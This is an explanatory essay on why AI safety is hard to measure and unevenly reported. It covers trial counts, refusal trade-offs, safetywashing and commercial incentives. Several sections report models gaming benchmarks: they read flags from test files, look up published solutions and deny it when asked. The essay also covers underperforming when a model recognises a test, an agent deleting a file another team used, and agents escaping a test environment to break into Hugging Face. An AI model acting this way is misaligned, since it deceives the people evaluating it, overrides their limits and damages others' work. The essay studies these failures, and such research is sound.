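Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only 5 of 63 for responsible AI. Stanford HAI warns that this gap does not mean they ignore safety, because they also run internal tests and have people attack their models to find weaknesses. But they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

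Difficulty of scoring explains little of this gap, because some of the benchmarks that developers left out are easy to score. BBQ, which tests for social bias, and WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, both use multiple-choice questions, so a program can mark them as easily as a mathematics test. Stanford HAI attributes part of the problem to context, since a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis. But it adds that tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) apply more uniformly, and developers report those inconsistently too. Some developers may consider the public tests outdated and prefer their own.

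### How many clean trials are enough?

Some safety properties really are hard to score, and one reason is that the failures that matter may be rare. Let p be the probability that a model fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs so many clean trials that a model failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

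(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same conclusion requires about 47,400 trials. By comparison, 500 questions are usually enough to distinguish a model that gets half of them right from one that gets 60% right.

A program can run 30,000 short questions cheaply, but if a person has to spend five minutes judging each answer, the work takes 2,500 hours. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a service that handles 10 million requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

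The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Go players used KataGo for years without noticing a flaw that a trained attacker then exploited in almost every game. Similarly, Stanford HAI reports that several leading language models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Trials without failures put an upper bound on how often a model fails on the kind of input the tester sampled, but they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could find.

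### Absences and disguises

Safety often means that something does not happen, and a model can achieve this while being useless. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a test that counted only harmful answers would rank it first. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* therefore uses two numbers: how often a model gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and how often it refuses harmless prompts that look harmful. Someone still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept for one fewer unsafe answer.

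A low count of failures may also mean that nobody looked closely. In Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and a program checks whether the flag is correct. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the flag from the testing system's files.

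Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating than Kouremetis's audit, which found it in 37.1% of passes. The US standards institute NIST found it in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. NIST counted logs rather than passes, and the audits covered different models, but some of the gap probably comes from how carefully the auditors read the records. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

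Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never cheats on the ones it recognises. Its measured cheating rate will be 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Running 30,000 trials would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Developers take this possibility seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on awareness of evaluation and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

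### Does alignment have a right answer?

More trials and closer audits would reduce some of these problems. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML conference paper, that safety has a deeper problem. Whether a system is aligned with human values, interpretable or safe depends on standards that people have to work out together and continue to dispute. By contrast, whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging, and the rules of Go are fixed before play begins. Decades of use have also given researchers some confidence that better capability scores mean real progress, but nobody has yet shown this for alignment scores.

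If the field adopts a convenient measure of alignment anyway, Lotfi and colleagues expect it to make rapid progress on whatever that measure captures, but to lose ideas that score badly and might have proved essential later. Around 2000, for example, many researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, a rival method that scored better on the benchmarks of the time. A few kept working on neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI.

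Disputes over which standard of fairness to use can make a single score impossible. Suppose a bank tries to predict which borrowers will default. In group A, 50 of 100 borrowers will default, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. In both groups, the bank's system flags 80% of those who will default and wrongly flags 20% of those who will repay.

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
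|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| **Group B** | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The system makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable for someone in group B. When groups differ in this way, no imperfect system of this kind can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a flag. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof of this conflict. The bank cannot determine which kind of fairness it should choose by collecting more data.

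The argument works less well for other safety properties. People invented the rules of Go too, and the game is easy to score because everyone accepts them. Most people would also accept that an agent should not delete a colleague's files without permission or tamper with the program that grades it. Once people agree on a rule, a computer can often check whether an agent broke it. Lotfi and colleagues could reply that no list of rules adds up to alignment. That is a good reason not to treat any one score as a measure of the whole, but it does not make the individual rules hard to test.

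An objective answer also doesn't guarantee a valid score. Any judge would agree on whether a Cybench flag is correct, but counting correct flags overstated the models' legitimate success rate by more than half.

Lotfi and colleagues concede that no one can observe the innovations that benchmarks prevented. They also say that commercial organisation and the cost of computing help narrow research. They offer their proposals as a hedge, not as a replacement for benchmarks. One proposal is that conferences rank papers in several ways, perhaps by novelty as well as benchmark results, and accept the best from each ranking. This seems sensible under uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that convenient scoring has held back safety so far.

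### Safety scores that measure general ability

A test can be labeled a safety test and still measure something else. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined this problem across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one number, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

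The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)].

Suppose five models rank in the same order on both tests, except that the top two swap places. The sum of d² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A safety benchmark with a correlation this high adds little to what the capability tests show. A developer could train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher score as progress on safety.

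Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated highly with general capability. Scores on others, such as tests of social bias, correlated much less. They proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals that are separable from general capability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* later cited the finding as a further reason to doubt the validity of current benchmarking.

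The proposal has a weakness, because greater capability can itself make a system safer. A self-driving car that sees better will hit fewer pedestrians. A high correlation with capability means that a test gives little separate information about safety work, but the property it measures may still be important and the improvement may still be real.

More recent results show that some safety properties vary independently of ability. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, does not penalize models for declining to answer. In Stanford HAI's figures, the rate of false answers was 89% for GPT-5.4, 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. Researchers therefore have a convenient way to score whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly, and it does not simply reward larger models.

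### When cheating changes form

A safety score can also improve more than the behaviour does. Kouremetis tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating on Cybench. The milder version told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The stricter one listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But under the stricter version, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given instructions.

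The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. An auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement. Training on that partial measure could make the problem worse, because a model might learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that the measure detects.

A developer who relies on a partial measure of safety is still working on the problem rather than neglecting it. The experiment supports Lotfi and colleagues' warning about proxies better than it supports the claim that researchers avoid working on safety because they can't score it.

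### Counting how often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of leading models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

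The table gives the share of runs in which selected models cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The figures for Anthropic and SpaceXAI come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
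| **Anthropic** | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| **Google** | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| **SpaceXAI** | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| **Google** | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating is equally hard to score for every developer, so scoring difficulty cannot explain why one model cheats almost 80 times as often as another. Differences in training methods, effort and priorities are more plausible explanations. The low rates also predate the tracker, so developers did not need a public leaderboard to reduce cheating. If convenient public scores have a strong effect, the developers with the worst results should now improve quickly.

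The test can distinguish a cheating rate of 0.8% from one of 62.8%, but it cannot rule out rare failures. Even if every scenario had ten variants, each model would complete only 1,250 runs. If a model never cheated in those runs, that would show, at best, a cheating rate below about 1 in 400. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the actual upper bound would be higher.

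Most of the scenarios involve ordinary work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the reason for testing such work, which is that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, the pursuit of a capability score led directly to a safety failure when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

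### Research that grew without a leaderboard

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. It accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, more than any other safety topic, although it has no dominant leaderboard. Lotfi and colleagues say that its researchers have not even agreed on what interpretability requires. The field's size suggests that researchers don't avoid a topic just because it is hard to score.

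Adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when someone tampers with its input, is much easier to score than interpretability because researchers can attack a model and count how often they succeed. It was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, which fits the idea that easy scoring attracts early work. But in 2023 interpretability overtook robustness, which has 298 papers in total. A safety topic could therefore grow without convenient scoring, and convenient scoring was not enough to keep robustness in the lead.

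Other evidence fits the convenience explanation better. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks had appeared in 2023. The share of safety papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2024. New benchmarks may have made it easier to start and publish a safety project. However, the success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had drawn attention to the risks of language models, which could have led to both the benchmarks and the papers.

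Scientific recognition and institutional support probably helped too. Lotfi and colleagues mention awards for alignment and safety papers at major conferences since 2023, interpretability teams at leading companies, and government safety institutes in several countries. Dedicated safety money explains only part of the growth, since 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with an available full text had an identified link to a specialist safety organisation, programme or funder.

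### What companies pay for

Commercial incentives explain the uneven attention to safety better than the difficulty of scoring it does. In 2025, Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed businesses about which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively reducing.

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively reduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccuracy** | 74% | 71% |
| **Cybersecurity** | 72% | 61% |
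| **Autonomous or unintended actions** | 44% | 29% |
| **Equity and fairness** | 30% | 22% |
| **Environmental impact** | 14% | 6% |

An AI system's energy use is fairly easy to measure, and Lotfi and colleagues give energy efficiency as an example of a goal that suits benchmarks. Yet a survey of organisations that use AI, not only those that develop it, found that few were acting on environmental impact. Far more were working on accuracy and cybersecurity, which are harder to assess, but where failures can directly cost a business money. The survey is indirect evidence about research, but it suggests what customers will ask developers for.

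Companies also have reasons to hide information that would be easy to provide. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing resources and effects after release. Stanford HAI reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, after rising the year before. Changes in what the index covers can affect the average, but when a company withholds facts about its own training data, the reason is not that they are hard to measure.

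Commercial incentives sometimes favor safety. In the same survey, 62% of businesses named security and risk as a main obstacle to the full use of AI agents, more than named any other obstacle. A developer can therefore gain customers by building agents that stay within their instructions. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents to businesses, have reduced cheating so far. Customer demand for safety is weaker when the harms fall on other people.

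Scoring can still matter because it affects what customers can learn about an agent. A business can't easily tell from a demonstration whether an agent will cheat on 1% of tasks or 50%. InternetUA reports that most public safety data come from developers' own tests, and that Gray Swan wants to help businesses judge the risks of particular models. If there were a trustworthy public score, a developer whose agents cheat could lose sales even if no customer had caught them.
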